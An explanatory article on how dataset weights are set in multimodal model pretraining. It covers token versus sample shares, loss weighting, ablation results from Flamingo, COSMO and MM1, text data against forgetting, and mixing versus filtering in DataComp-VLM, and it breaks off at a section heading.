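# Data Mixtures in Multimodal Pretraining: How Datasets Are Weighted and How Much Each One Contributes

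## What is a training mixture, and what does a dataset's weight control?

A large multimodal model is a neural network that takes in text and images, and sometimes audio or video. Its developers train it on many datasets at once, such as captioned photographs, web pages, books, computer code, and questions about charts. The training mixture sets how much the training program draws from each dataset, and a dataset's weight is its share of the total. Two teams that start from the same datasets and spend the same amount on computing can end up with quite different models if one gives captions a weight of 10% and the other 50%.

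### How a model trains on text and images

The network processes tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. In training, the network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the error in this prediction. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens of general material.

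Images have to be turned into sequences too. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, a study led from Apple, used a simple method. They resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector like those that represent text tokens, and these vectors go into the sequence where the picture belongs. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, instead used a discrete image tokenizer, which converts a picture into a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 131,000. A model can then predict image tokens the way it predicts text tokens.

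Both studies concern native multimodal models, which train from scratch on several kinds of input together. The more common design is late fusion, in which developers use a small connector to join a pretrained language model to a pretrained vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) calls this the "now-standard recipe". In *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the encoder produces 1,024 visual tokens for each large image tile, and the connector compresses them to 256 before they reach the language model. One advantage of late fusion is that connecting two pretrained networks often takes less computing than training both from scratch (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*).

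Developers use the word "native" loosely. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) applies it to a model that trains on a mix of text and images from the first step but takes its vision encoder from another model, Qwen3-VL.

The design also changes what a published mixture means. The Youtu team gave multimodal data 10% to 15% of the tokens, depending on the stage. Wang and colleagues used about 2.5 parts of multimodal data to one part of text-only data, or roughly 70% multimodal. Much of that gap probably arises because Wang's team started from language models already pretrained on text, and their ratio doesn't count that earlier text.

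Developers rarely use one mixture for all of training. After pretraining, they often train the model for a shorter phase on more specialised, higher-quality data, which many call midtraining, and then fine-tune it on the kinds of tasks users will set. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as an intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning, and that typically mixes code, mathematics and instruction-style material into general data.

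Dataset shares change from one training phase to the next. In the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), pretraining gives more weight to captions and general image and document understanding, while later phases put more emphasis on harder reasoning data and grounding data, which ties words to places in a picture. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), fine-tuning began with nine text samples for every multimodal one and then moved to equal numbers. In *DecoupleMix* (2026), Xie, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance first trained only the connector, on 8 billion tokens of captioned images, before mixing in other data. A single list of shares therefore describes one phase of training, and a finished model may have been trained with four or five such lists.

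### Four types of data

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) presents an open benchmark for comparing ways of building a training set. Its 160 datasets total 6 trillion tokens and are sorted into four types: image-caption pairs, interleaved documents, text-only data and instruction data.

One encyclopedia page can illustrate all of these kinds of data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, uses the Wikipedia article on Half Dome, a granite peak in California, to show how a page yields several pieces of text that match a picture. The photograph and the line printed beneath it are an image-caption pair. The whole article, with its pictures in their original places, is an interleaved document. Without the pictures, the article is text-only data, like a novel or a file of code. The photograph combined with a question ("Which face of the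 peak is nearly vertical?") and its answer ("The northwest face") is instruction data.

Real collections are less tidy. The Youtu team collected its interleaved documents from web pages, digitised books and scientific papers. It also keeps a separate family for "trajectories", step-by-step records of spatial reasoning that other developers might classify as instruction data. A caption can be a single line, while an interleaved document can run to thousands of tokens, and this difference affects what a weight means.

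### The mixture as a point on a simplex

With k datasets, the mixture is a list h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₖ) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two datasets and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents training on one dataset alone, and the centre gives each dataset a weight of one third.

The training program draws its next piece of data from dataset i with probability hᵢ. Write θ for the model's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on dataset i. What the optimisation algorithm works to reduce is then

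L(θ) = h₁L₁(θ) + h₂L₂(θ) + … + hₖLₖ(θ),

the average of the datasets' losses, weighted by h. So a weight controls how hard each dataset pulls on the parameters. On average, each step is a compromise between the adjustments that the single datasets would call for, in the proportions h. Because the shares sum to 1, a dataset can only gain weight at the expense of others. The experimenters in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) gave 30% of their training sequences to image-text data, and at equal compute their models trained on about 30% fewer text tokens than a text-only model did.

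Training minimises this average with h held fixed. Choosing h requires a separate measure, such as the loss on held-out data of the kind developers care about, because minimising L over h as well would put all the weight on whichever dataset is easiest to predict. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as two nested problems. The inner one trains a model on a given mixture, and the outer one searches for the mixture whose trained model scores best.

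Finding the best mixture directly would take a full training run for every candidate. Researchers instead use proxy models, which are smaller versions of the model they plan to build and take less compute to train. Some use the best proxy mixture unchanged for the large model. Others, such as Shukor and colleagues, fit a formula to the small runs and use it to predict the large model's results. Xie and colleagues searched for their mixture with runs of 2.5 to 10 billion tokens before training the final model on 80 billion. Using a proxy's best mixture unchanged assumes that mixtures rank in much the same order on the proxy as on the large model, as Chen and colleagues state explicitly.

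### Three things called "weight"

The formula does not define one "piece of data." Suppose a program draws caption pairs and text documents equally often. Each caption pair has 256 image tokens and 30 text tokens, and each document has 1,000 text tokens.

| | Caption pairs | Text documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one example | 286 | 1,000 |
| Share of examples | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tokens | 22% | 78% |
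| Share of scored tokens, if only text counts | 3% | 97% |

The last row assumes that the loss is computed on text tokens only, as many developers do, so the image is context for the caption and the model isn't trained to predict it. Wang and colleagues did this, and in conversations they scored only the tokens of the reply. A caption pair then has 30 scored tokens against the document's 1,000, so "half the data" supplies about 3% of the scored tokens. For a model that also predicts image tokens, like those of Khandelwal and colleagues, the share would stay near 22%.

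A loss weight multiplies the loss and leaves the sampling unchanged. In the Youtu team's version, an example with n scored tokens counts in proportion to n raised to a power α. With α = 1, every token counts equally, and the captions in the table keep their 3% share. With α = 0, every example counts equally, and the captions get 50%. With α = ½, the square root, they get 15%, because √30 is about 5.5 and √1,000 is about 31.6. The Youtu team uses α = 1 for most of training and α = ½ in the last stage, where very long examples would otherwise dominate. Wang and colleagues apply an equivalent square-root rule, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits square-root reweighting with better multimodal performance without hurting text performance. A list of sampling shares doesn't show which α was used, although the choice can move the captions' influence from 3% to 50%.

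Loss weights can also apply to whole modalities. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), the total loss is the sum of a text loss and an image-generation loss, each with a fixed multiplier, for example 1 for text and 3 for images. The paper also tests an adaptive scheme that sets each multiplier to a running average of the size of the two losses, divided by that modality's current loss, so the two weighted losses are equal even when one task is harder.

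Shares of samples and shares of tokens also differ widely in real mixtures. *InternVideo3* (2026) restabilised its model after an architecture change by training it further on 16 million samples, in what it calls a "balanced three-way mixture". The samples are 30% text, 55% image-text pairs and 15% video captions, but the video captions make up the largest share of tokens, at 43% (5.8 billion of about 13.5 billion). In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which lists both counts for each dataset, MapTrace has less than a fifth as many samples as LLaVA-OV 1.5 Instruct but 60% as many tokens.

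The Youtu team has a rule against comparing a ratio over samples with a ratio over tokens. Few published mixtures make this rule easy to follow. The model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, a small reference model from the DataComp-VLM project, lists 10% captions, 70% visual instruction data, 15% text and 5% multimodal documents, without specifying whether these are shares of samples or tokens. Wang and colleagues' ratio of 2.5 to 1 has no unit either. Khandelwal and colleagues, however, define their weights as shares of tokens.

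### Why weights differ from dataset sizes

The easiest way to set weights is to pool all the datasets and draw examples at random, which weights each dataset by its size. Chen and colleagues count this proportional sampling among the common defaults in large-scale training. Xie and colleagues similarly describe the usual practice for vision-language models as combining every dataset that passes a quality filter.

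Proportional sampling spreads repetition evenly, so no dataset repeats far more often than the rest. But web captions are easy to collect in very large numbers, so they can dominate the mixture. CLIP, an early image-text model, trained on 400 million caption-image pairs. If a collection of that size were pooled with the 7.2 million samples of LLaVA-OV 1.5 Instruct, captions would make up 98% of the draws. PathVQA, a set of pathology questions with 13,800 samples in the Apertus list, would come up about once in 30,000 draws if it were added to this pool.

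Uniform sampling gives every dataset the same weight, whatever its size. Temperature sampling falls between proportional and uniform sampling. It raises each dataset's share of the data to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the weights are proportional to dataset size, and as T grows they become more equal. In a mixture of two datasets, one with 1% of the data gets about 9% of the draws at T = 2 and about 20% at T = 3.33, the value developers chose for several multilingual text models.

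A dataset weighted above its proportional share repeats more often. The repetition ratio measures this as the number of tokens drawn from a dataset divided by the number of unique tokens in it. For example, if a dataset has 2 billion unique tokens and a weight of 10% in a 100-billion-token run, the program draws 10 billion tokens from it. The repetition ratio is 5, so the model trains on each token five times on average.

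Later passes over a dataset help less than the first. Khandelwal and colleagues compared models trained on 5 billion unique tokens of image or audio data, repeated up to five times, with models trained on fresh data. At every model size, five passes over the 5 billion tokens did worse than a single pass over roughly 15 billion unique tokens, and gains were negligible beyond about two passes. A high weight on a small image dataset may therefore help much less than it appears to. One remedy is the UniMax rule, which spreads weight evenly across datasets but caps the number of times each can be repeated.

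A training run need not repeat data if the supply is large enough. The Youtu team had 13.45 trillion text tokens and 1.7 trillion multimodal tokens available and trained on 15.2 trillion, or about one pass over everything. Over the whole run, the datasets' weights are therefore nearly proportional to their sizes, but the team chose the order of the data and each dataset's share at each stage.

### What developers disclose

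The leading laboratories do not publish their mixtures. Khandelwal and colleagues write that training details are kept as "trade secrets", and Xie and colleagues make the same complaint about proprietary models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Public evidence comes from open projects such as DataComp-VLM and Apertus, and from a few company papers, including some from Apple and ByteDance.

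A disclosed mixture often shows only what one team chose. *Penguin-VL* (2026) reports that 64% of its roughly 121 million pretraining samples were general captions, and that text-only data was included so the model would not lose its language skills during multimodal training. These figures don't show how the model would compare with one trained on, say, 30% captions. Some open-weight teams have compared mixtures, but according to *20/20 Vision Language Models*, they do so within a single model recipe and test only whether one mixture raises an overall benchmark score.

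Controlled experiments still have to answer which mixture is best for a given model, token budget and purpose, and how much each dataset contributed to the finished model's performance. The second question is hard to answer because the shares must sum to 1, so other data has to replace any dataset that is removed.

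## What does each kind of data add to the finished model?

The most direct way to measure what a data type adds is an ablation, in which researchers train the model again without that data and compare the scores. The difference is what the data type adds to the rest of the mixture, which may be less than a model would learn from it alone.

### Removing one dataset at a time

DeepMind ran one of the first such experiments on Flamingo, its family of vision-language models (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). The researchers connected a pretrained language model to a pretrained vision encoder and kept the parameters of both fixed. They trained only a module that condenses each image into 64 tokens and extra layers that let the language model use those tokens.

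Their data came from four web collections. M3W held interleaved documents from about 43 million web pages. ALIGN held 1.8 billion images with alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures. LTIP held 312 million images with longer captions, and VTP held 27 million short video clips with descriptions. The model minimised a weighted sum of the four losses:

L = 1.0 × L(M3W) + 0.2 × L(ALIGN) + 0.2 × L(LTIP) + 0.03 × L(VTP)

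These are loss weights, so they need not sum to 1. At each update, the training program computed a separate adjustment from a batch of each dataset, multiplied each by its weight and added the results. As shares of their total, the weights are 70% for M3W, 14% each for ALIGN and LTIP, and 2% for VTP. M3W's influence on the updates was probably greater than 70%, because the formula adds up the loss over all the text tokens in an example, and an M3W sequence had 256 tokens while an average ALIGN caption had 12.4. Taken literally, the formula gives M3W well over 90% of the weighted text tokens.

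For the ablations, Alayrac and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo on a shorter schedule. They tested it few-shot, with four solved examples in each prompt before the task. To get the overall score, they divided its result on each of five benchmarks by the best published result and averaged the five ratios.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment two years later in *COSMO*. They trained a model on 12 million interleaved documents, 4 million image-text pairs and 2 million video-text pairs, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks with eight solved examples in the prompt.

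| Training data | Flamingo, overall | Flamingo, COCO captions | Flamingo, VQAv2 questions | COSMO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.7 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 38.0 |
| Without interleaved documents | 53.4 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 20.1 |
| Without image-text pairs | 60.9 | 66.3 | 51.6 | 20.5 |
| Without video-text pairs | 67.3 | 84.2 | 53.9 | 36.1 |

(The COSMO paper prints 18.5 for the run without image-text pairs, but the six scores beside it average 20.5.)

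Removing interleaved documents caused the largest, or nearly the largest, drop in scores for both Flamingo and COSMO. In Flamingo, about 70% of that drop came from the two captioning tests, which measure overlap with captions written by people. Scores on the three question-answering tests fell by 3 to 6 points. The COSMO figures are harder to interpret because interleaved documents made up two thirds of the samples, so removing them also removed most of the data.

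How the datasets are combined can matter as much as which ones are used. When Alayrac and colleagues updated the model on one dataset at a time, in rotation, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.9, a bigger drop than from removing all the video. The method of combining datasets also mattered when they pretrained small versions of the vision encoder. LTIP alone gave 40.8% accuracy on ImageNet image classification, and ALIGN alone gave 35.2%, although it is about six times larger. Summing the adjustments from both gave 45.6%, while mixing examples from both into the same batches gave 38.6%, worse than LTIP alone.

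Later developers kept interleaved documents and Flamingo's practice of tuning dataset weights on a small model and reusing them on larger ones. Many of them stopped freezing the language model, which made text-only data much more important.

### What captions and interleaved documents teach

The Flamingo and COSMO experiments removed whole data types, so they couldn't show how much of each a model needs. In *MM1* (March 2024), McKinzie, Gan and colleagues at Apple instead used five ratios of captions to interleaved documents to pretrain a model built on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. They tested each resulting model on eight captioning and question-answering benchmarks, both few-shot and zero-shot (with no solved examples in the prompt).

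As the caption share increased, the zero-shot average rose steadily from 25.8% to 39.3%, while the few-shot averages fell overall. With eight examples in the prompt, the average stayed above 61% as long as at least half the data was interleaved, but fell to 45% with no interleaved data. With four examples, it fell from 58% to 43.7%.

The form of the data probably explains this. A caption is short, closely tied to its picture, and preceded by little text, so a model can predict it well only by using the image. This trains the model to link words to visual content. Caption data also resembles the zero-shot test, where the model gets one picture and has to describe it. McKinzie and colleagues point out that three of their eight benchmarks are captioning tests, and that zero-shot scores before fine-tuning mostly reflect how closely the mixture resembles the test format.

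The link between words and pictures is looser in an interleaved document. Alayrac and colleagues give the example of a page with photographs of a dog and a cat, where "This is my cat!" may come before or after the cat's photograph and a scraping program can't determine which. They paired text with the previous or next image at random, which did slightly better than always using the previous image, even though about half the pairings were wrong.

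Interleaved documents provide several images in one sequence, with text that refers to them. A few-shot prompt has a similar structure, with a series of pictures and answers followed by a new picture. Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether the number of images matters by choosing three sets of 4 million documents from one interleaved collection. With eight examples in the prompt, the model trained on the documents with the most images scored 73.5, compared with 71.3 for a random selection and 52.4 for documents with a single image. So the number of images in a document seems to matter more for this skill than whether it came from a web page.

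McKinzie and colleagues settled on captions, interleaved documents and text in a ratio of 5:5:1, or 45%, 45% and 10% in their final models of up to 30 billion parameters. They called this a good balance, and it is a compromise between tests that favor different mixtures. When they fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data, the one pretrained only on captions had the best average benchmark score. Those benchmarks are zero-shot and most use a single image per question, so they did not measure what models learn from interleaved documents. A developer building a chat assistant for single images could take these experiments as evidence for favoring captions.

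Caption quality also matters. Adding synthetic captions that made up only 7% of all the caption data raised MM1's few-shot averages by 2.4 and 4 points. When Alayrac and colleagues replaced their own image-text pairs with a public collection of 400 million pairs, Flamingo's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.4.

Of the three data types in the MM1 ratio, interleaved documents have lost the most share in some later recipes. The DataComp-VLM reference model, for example, gave them 5%. The share of text-only data has grown.

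### Text-only data and the forgetting of language skills

A language model pretrained on text can lose some of what it learned when its parameters change to fit image captions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It affects image tests as well as text tests, because questions about pictures often require facts and reasoning that the model learned from text.

Flamingo's ablations suggest that text data can undo most of the damage caused by training the language model along with the new layers. That training lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7. On OKVQA, a benchmark of image questions that need outside knowledge, the score fell from 42.1 to 33.7. Alayrac and colleagues then added MassiveText, the corpus on which the language model had pretrained, with a loss weight of 1.0. The overall score recovered to 68.6 and OKVQA to 42.5, slightly above its original level. The added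 text may not account for the whole recovery, because in this run they also adjusted the language model in steps a tenth as large as those for the new layers.

They froze the language model anyway. The frozen version scored a little higher than the one co-trained on text, and each update took about a third of the computation.

Text quality also matters, mainly for answering questions. Alayrac and colleagues swapped in a frozen language model pretrained on C4, a smaller and less filtered web corpus. The score on OKVQA, a question-answering test, dropped from 42.1 to 34.4, while the score on VATEX, a video-captioning test, barely changed.

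McKinzie and colleagues instead trained the whole model, with text-only data in the mixture. The value of that data depended on what it was combined with. Adding it to captions improved both the few-shot scores and the scores on text benchmarks. Adding it to interleaved documents also raised the text scores but slightly lowered the multimodal scores, probably because interleaved documents already contain long passages of text.

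The Chinese phone maker vivo raised the text share much further. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a 2.9-billion-parameter model for phones. Its predecessor was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, about 5% of them text-only. The new model's joint pretraining used 4 trillion tokens, 40% of them text-only. The next stage, which concentrated on reasoning, used 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 1.3 trillion (52%) were text.

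vivo AI Lab had previously tried two other remedies for forgetting: freezing part of the language model and lowering the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Both protected language skills but noticeably weakened the model's understanding of images. A larger text share protected language skills without that cost. vivo AI Lab states this comparison in words and attaches no scores to it where it explains the mixture, and the new model also had four times as much joint-pretraining data as the old one, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled ablation.

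This seems to contradict Flamingo, where freezing the language model worked better. The difference is probably due to the architecture. Flamingo-3B had about 1.2 billion trainable parameters in the layers inserted into its frozen language model, nearly as many as the language model itself, so those layers had plenty of capacity to learn about images. BlueLM-2.5-3B connects its vision encoder to the language model through a small two-layer network, which leaves much less capacity to learn when the language model is frozen.

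### When images enter training

Most late-fusion developers finish pretraining the language model before they show it any images. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained about 300 models to test whether this is too late.

Keh and colleagues worked mostly with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 4.3 trillion tokens of text. Its developers had saved copies at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through pretraining. Keh and colleagues trained each copy, the finished model and an untrained model for 28 billion tokens on a mixture of 90% text and 10% captions. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data and tested it on six image benchmarks and a set of text benchmarks.

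Scores rose with more text pretraining up to the 80% copy, then fell for the finished model. Starting from the 80% copy was about 2% better than starting from the finished model, on average across the six image tasks. But the two runs also differed in learning rate. Training programs usually lower it gradually, and by the end of text pretraining it was so low that the model could hardly learn anything new. Keh and colleagues therefore raised it again for the finished model, while the 80% copy continued on its original schedule. The gain may come from introducing images earlier, from avoiding the second increase in the learning rate, or from both. Training an 80% copy with the same increase would have separated the two effects.

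Next they held the starting point at 80% and varied the share of captions. At this model size, 10% to 20% worked best, and training on captions alone sharply lowered both image and text scores. Small changes in the share seem to matter little. In separate runs that started from the 20% copy, models with 1%, 5% and 10% image data scored about 75.4, 76.4 and 76.5 on VQAv2 after two passes of fine-tuning. Changing the random seed moved the scores by up to 0.6 points at 1% and by less than 0.2 at the larger shares, so the difference between 5% and 10% is within the noise.

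When training started from scratch instead, every addition of captions lowered both image and text scores. A model trained on only 28 billion tokens has barely learned language, and captions take up tokens it needs to learn it. Keh and colleagues think longer runs might reverse the result. The best image share was also larger for a 79-million-parameter model than for the 1.4-billion-parameter one, so it seems to depend on model size.

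Only one experiment tested the idea at 7 billion parameters. Starting about halfway through its planned text pretraining, one model trained on a mix containing 10% captions for 140 billion tokens, while the other received only text. After the same fine-tuning, the first model scored 5.2 points higher on TextVQA (reading text in pictures), 5.3 points higher on RefCOCO (finding a described object) and 1.7 points higher on VQAv2. Because the experiment compared pretraining with and without images, it leaves open whether a larger model does better when images are added 80% of the way through text pretraining than when they are added at the end.

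Even a 90% text share did not prevent forgetting. Keh and colleagues measure text ability as the average number of points above random guessing:

| Stage | Average on text benchmarks | ARC Easy (school science) | PubMedQA (medical research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text-only model | 29.7 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
| 80% copy, before images | 25.7 | 74.7 | 66.2 |
| After 28 billion tokens of text and captions | 21.3 | 72.3 | 38.6 |
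| After instruction fine-tuning | 15.4 | 59.3 | 35.0 |

By the end, about half of the finished text-only model's advantage over guessing was gone. There were two drops after images were added, and the larger came from fine-tuning, which used image instruction data and no general text. A mixture that protects language skills during pretraining may therefore achieve little if fine-tuning leaves out text. McKinzie and colleagues included a small text-only set in fine-tuning for this reason, and vivo AI Lab used roughly equal numbers of text and multimodal instructions.

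### Instruction data

Instruction data resembles the tests, with a question and a short answer, so it partly teaches the model how to reply. Much of McKinzie and colleagues' fine-tuning data included an instruction to answer with "a single word or phrase", the format many benchmarks expect. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.2 on VQAv2 with no examples in the prompt before fine-tuning and 82.0 after it. The second score also benefited from higher-resolution images, and the fine-tuning set included VQAv2's training questions.

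A benchmark can also mark a sensible reply wrong because of its form. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and some have no answer. Keh and colleagues found that their small model often replied "I don't know" or left the reply blank when the expected answer was "unanswerable", and these replies were marked wrong. The team left VizWiz out of its averages.

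Keh and colleagues tested whether instruction data is also useful in pretraining. They kept 90% text and gradually replaced the 10% captions with instruction data. Scores on questions about images fell on every benchmark, while text scores improved slightly. They suspected overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones.

The experiment probably measures the harm of heavy repetition as much as the value of instruction data. The instruction set had 665,000 examples, each with 729 image tokens plus some text. A 10% share of 28 billion tokens is 2.8 billion, enough for roughly four to six passes over the set, and fine-tuning added four more. When Keh and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning separately, scores got worse after four passes.

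This matters because the DataComp-VLM reference model, which gave visual instruction data a weight of 70%, appears to support the opposite conclusion. That project had a much larger pool of data, so it had far less need to repeat examples.

### Mixtures that developers have disclosed

The table below lists mixtures from the projects discussed so far. The figure for DeepSeek-VL, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes second-hand from Keh and colleagues.

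| Model and source | Year | Stage | Unit of share | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues | 2022 | Multimodal pretraining, language model frozen | Loss weight | Interleaved 1.0; ALIGN captions 0.2; LTIP captions 0.2; video captions 0.03 |
| COSMO, Wang, Li and colleagues | 2024 | Multimodal pretraining, language model frozen | Samples in the pool | Image-text pairs 74%; interleaved images 23%; video-text pairs 2%; interleaved video 1% |
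| MM1, McKinzie and colleagues | 2024 | Multimodal pretraining | Sequences of up to 4,096 tokens | Captions 45%; interleaved 45%; text 10% |
| DeepSeek-VL, Keh and colleagues | 2024 | Multimodal pretraining | Not stated | Image data 30%; text 70% |
| 1.4-billion-parameter test model, Keh and colleagues | 2025 | Continued pretraining from the 80% copy | Tokens | Captions 10%; text 90% |
| BlueLM-2.5-3B, vivo AI Lab | 2025 | Joint general pretraining | Tokens | Image-text data 60%; text 40% |
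| BlueLM-2.5-3B, vivo AI Lab | 2025 | Reasoning stage | Tokens | Multimodal 48%; text 52% |
| InternVL3.5, Wang, Gao and colleagues | 2025 | Multimodal pretraining | Not stated | Multimodal to text, 2.5 to 1 |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | 2026 | Pretraining from the first step | Tokens | Multimodal 10–15%; text 85–90% |
| Penguin-VL | 2026 | Pretraining | Samples | General captions 64%; other data 36% |
| InternVideo3 | 2026 | Further training after an architecture change | Samples | Image-text pairs 55%; text 30%; video captions 15% |
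| DataComp-VLM 2B reference model | 2026 | Training of the released model | Not stated | Instruction 70%; text 15%; captions 10%; interleaved 5% |

Several rows are easy to misread. COSMO's percentages describe the data pool, but each training update used a batch of every data type, so video had more influence than you would expect from its 2% share. MM1 packed many captions into each sequence, so their 45% share of sequences is close to a 45% share of tokens. Their share of tokens would have been far smaller if each sequence had held a single caption.

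Flamingo and COSMO use no text-only data because their language models are frozen and can't lose their language ability. Among the other models, text makes up 10% to 90% of the data, with the highest shares in models that were still learning language when image training began. Interleaved documents make up a large share only in Flamingo, COSMO and MM1, and the developers of all three tested them few-shot.

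## Does the mixture matter more than the filtering of individual examples?

Developers can improve a training set without collecting new data by filtering it, which means scoring each example and discarding the bad ones, or by changing the mixture, which means giving some datasets more of the token budget than others. Xie and colleagues treat these as successive steps. They write that most work on vision-language data scores or keeps individual examples, while their own method divides a limited budget among the datasets that remain after filtering. "Curation" covers both steps, as well as removing duplicates and writing new examples.

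The early evidence favoured filtering, but it came from a different kind of model.

### Filtering web images for contrastive models

DataComp, a competition that began in 2023, fixes the model architecture and training settings so that participants compete only on data. The organisers supply pools of uncurated image-text pairs from the public internet, the largest with 12.8 billion pairs. One track lets participants bring outside data. In the other, the filtering track, participants choose only which pairs to keep, as *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) explains.

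The model is a version of CLIP, a contrastive model that doesn't generate text. It has one encoder for images and one for captions, and each turns its input into a vector. Training adjusts the encoders on batches of image-caption pairs so that each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model can label a photo by checking whether the photo's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". DataComp scores each model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks.

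Training on image-text pairs needs captions that describe their images, and a lot of alt text doesn't. A picture of a beach may have only a file name. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes the two main kinds of filter. The first checks the image or the text alone and removes obviously bad ones. The second uses a CLIP-style model to measure how well the image and text match, usually by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and removes pairs with low scores. Bordes and colleagues note that the makers of LAION, a large public dataset, filtered this way with OpenAI's original CLIP. They kept only 10% of the pairs they had crawled.

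Filtering worked well. The organisers' best dataset, DataComp-1B, trained a CLIP model to 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's model of the same size, with the same training procedure and compute. Later collections point the same way. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 public models trained on 24 datasets, and one of the best datasets by average model performance is DFN-5B, which a specially trained filtering network selected from large web crawls. (The models also differ in size and image resolution, so this is weaker evidence than the competition.)

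How strict a filter should be depends on the compute available. If a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool and the training budget stays the same, the model sees each remaining pair ten times as often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that a small set of high-quality pairs quickly loses its value when repeated, and that a long enough run does better if it also includes lower-quality pairs the model hasn't seen. The paper fits formulas that treat each quality tier as a separate pool and predict how well a model trained on a combination of tiers would perform, without having to train it. Choosing how strictly to filter therefore amounts to a mixture problem, with quality tiers in place of datasets.

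Other work on contrastive models also shifts from discarding data towards weighting it. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) uses the 11.49 million pairs that could still be downloaded from DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million. It reports a benefit from a mixture that emphasises the pairs its filter favours but keeps most of the pool's variety. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, 2026) labels 128 million pairs with the objects they show and uses the labels during training, without discarding any data beforehand.

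Some of the gains credited to filtering in 2023 may also have come from changes in the mixture. Bordes and colleagues report that one DataComp method selected web pairs that resembled the images in ImageNet. ImageNet was among the 38 tests, so this filter gave more weight to subjects the model would be tested on, whether or not it improved the quality of the pairs. Bordes and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's zero-shot score depends mostly on how often the tested concepts appear in its training data.

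### DataComp-VLM

DataComp-VLM, by Farina and colleagues, applies the competition's design to models that read images and write text. Participants have much wider choices than in the original competition because the data is of several types. They can filter, mix, reformat and sample from the 160 datasets and 6 trillion tokens described earlier. The models have 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, train on budgets of 6.25 billion to 200 billion tokens, and are tested on up to 52 benchmarks in nine domains.

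The budgets range from about a thousandth of the pool to a thirtieth, so every participant leaves out nearly all the data. The test of a filter is therefore whether the examples it selects work better than a random sample of the same size and composition.

The *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)* project aimed to learn how well common filters work, whether that changes with model size, how best to mix different kinds of data, and whether any gains last through later training stages, according to its project description from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body. EuroHPC JU awarded the project 82,500 node hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

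Farina and colleagues concluded that mixing, not filtering, is the key to a good training set. Mixtures with a lot of instruction data improved more than mixtures with a lot of captions as models and training budgets got larger. Their recommended dataset, DCVLM-Baseline, uses the same mixture as the DataComp-VLM reference model, with 70% instruction data.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens from DCVLM-Baseline averaged 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision. Farina and colleagues describe FineVision as the best previous open dataset for vision-language models. Its makers combined more than 200 public datasets, converted them to a common format, cleaned them and removed overlap with test questions, so it is much harder to beat than a raw web crawl.

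The lead was smaller for a smaller model. mlfoundations reports that a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens scored 51.7 on the core tasks, against 50.6 for a model trained on FineVision with the same architecture and budget. The FineVision model still did better on knowledge questions and on reading text and charts. The first model joins an existing vision encoder to an existing 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and training it took about 640 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Model size and token budget both differ between the two comparisons, so it is unclear which of them widened the lead.

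Some of the 5.4-point gain could come from better sources rather than the mixture, because DCVLM-Baseline and FineVision differ in which datasets they contain as well as in how they weight them. The evidence that mixing matters comes from comparing instruction-heavy and caption-heavy recipes drawn from the same pool.

Such a high share of instruction data requires a large supply. If the shares are measured in tokens, a 200-billion-token run uses about 140 billion tokens of instruction data. Supplying that many from the small instruction set of Keh and colleagues would mean repeating it 200 to 300 times.

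### How a filter changes the mixture

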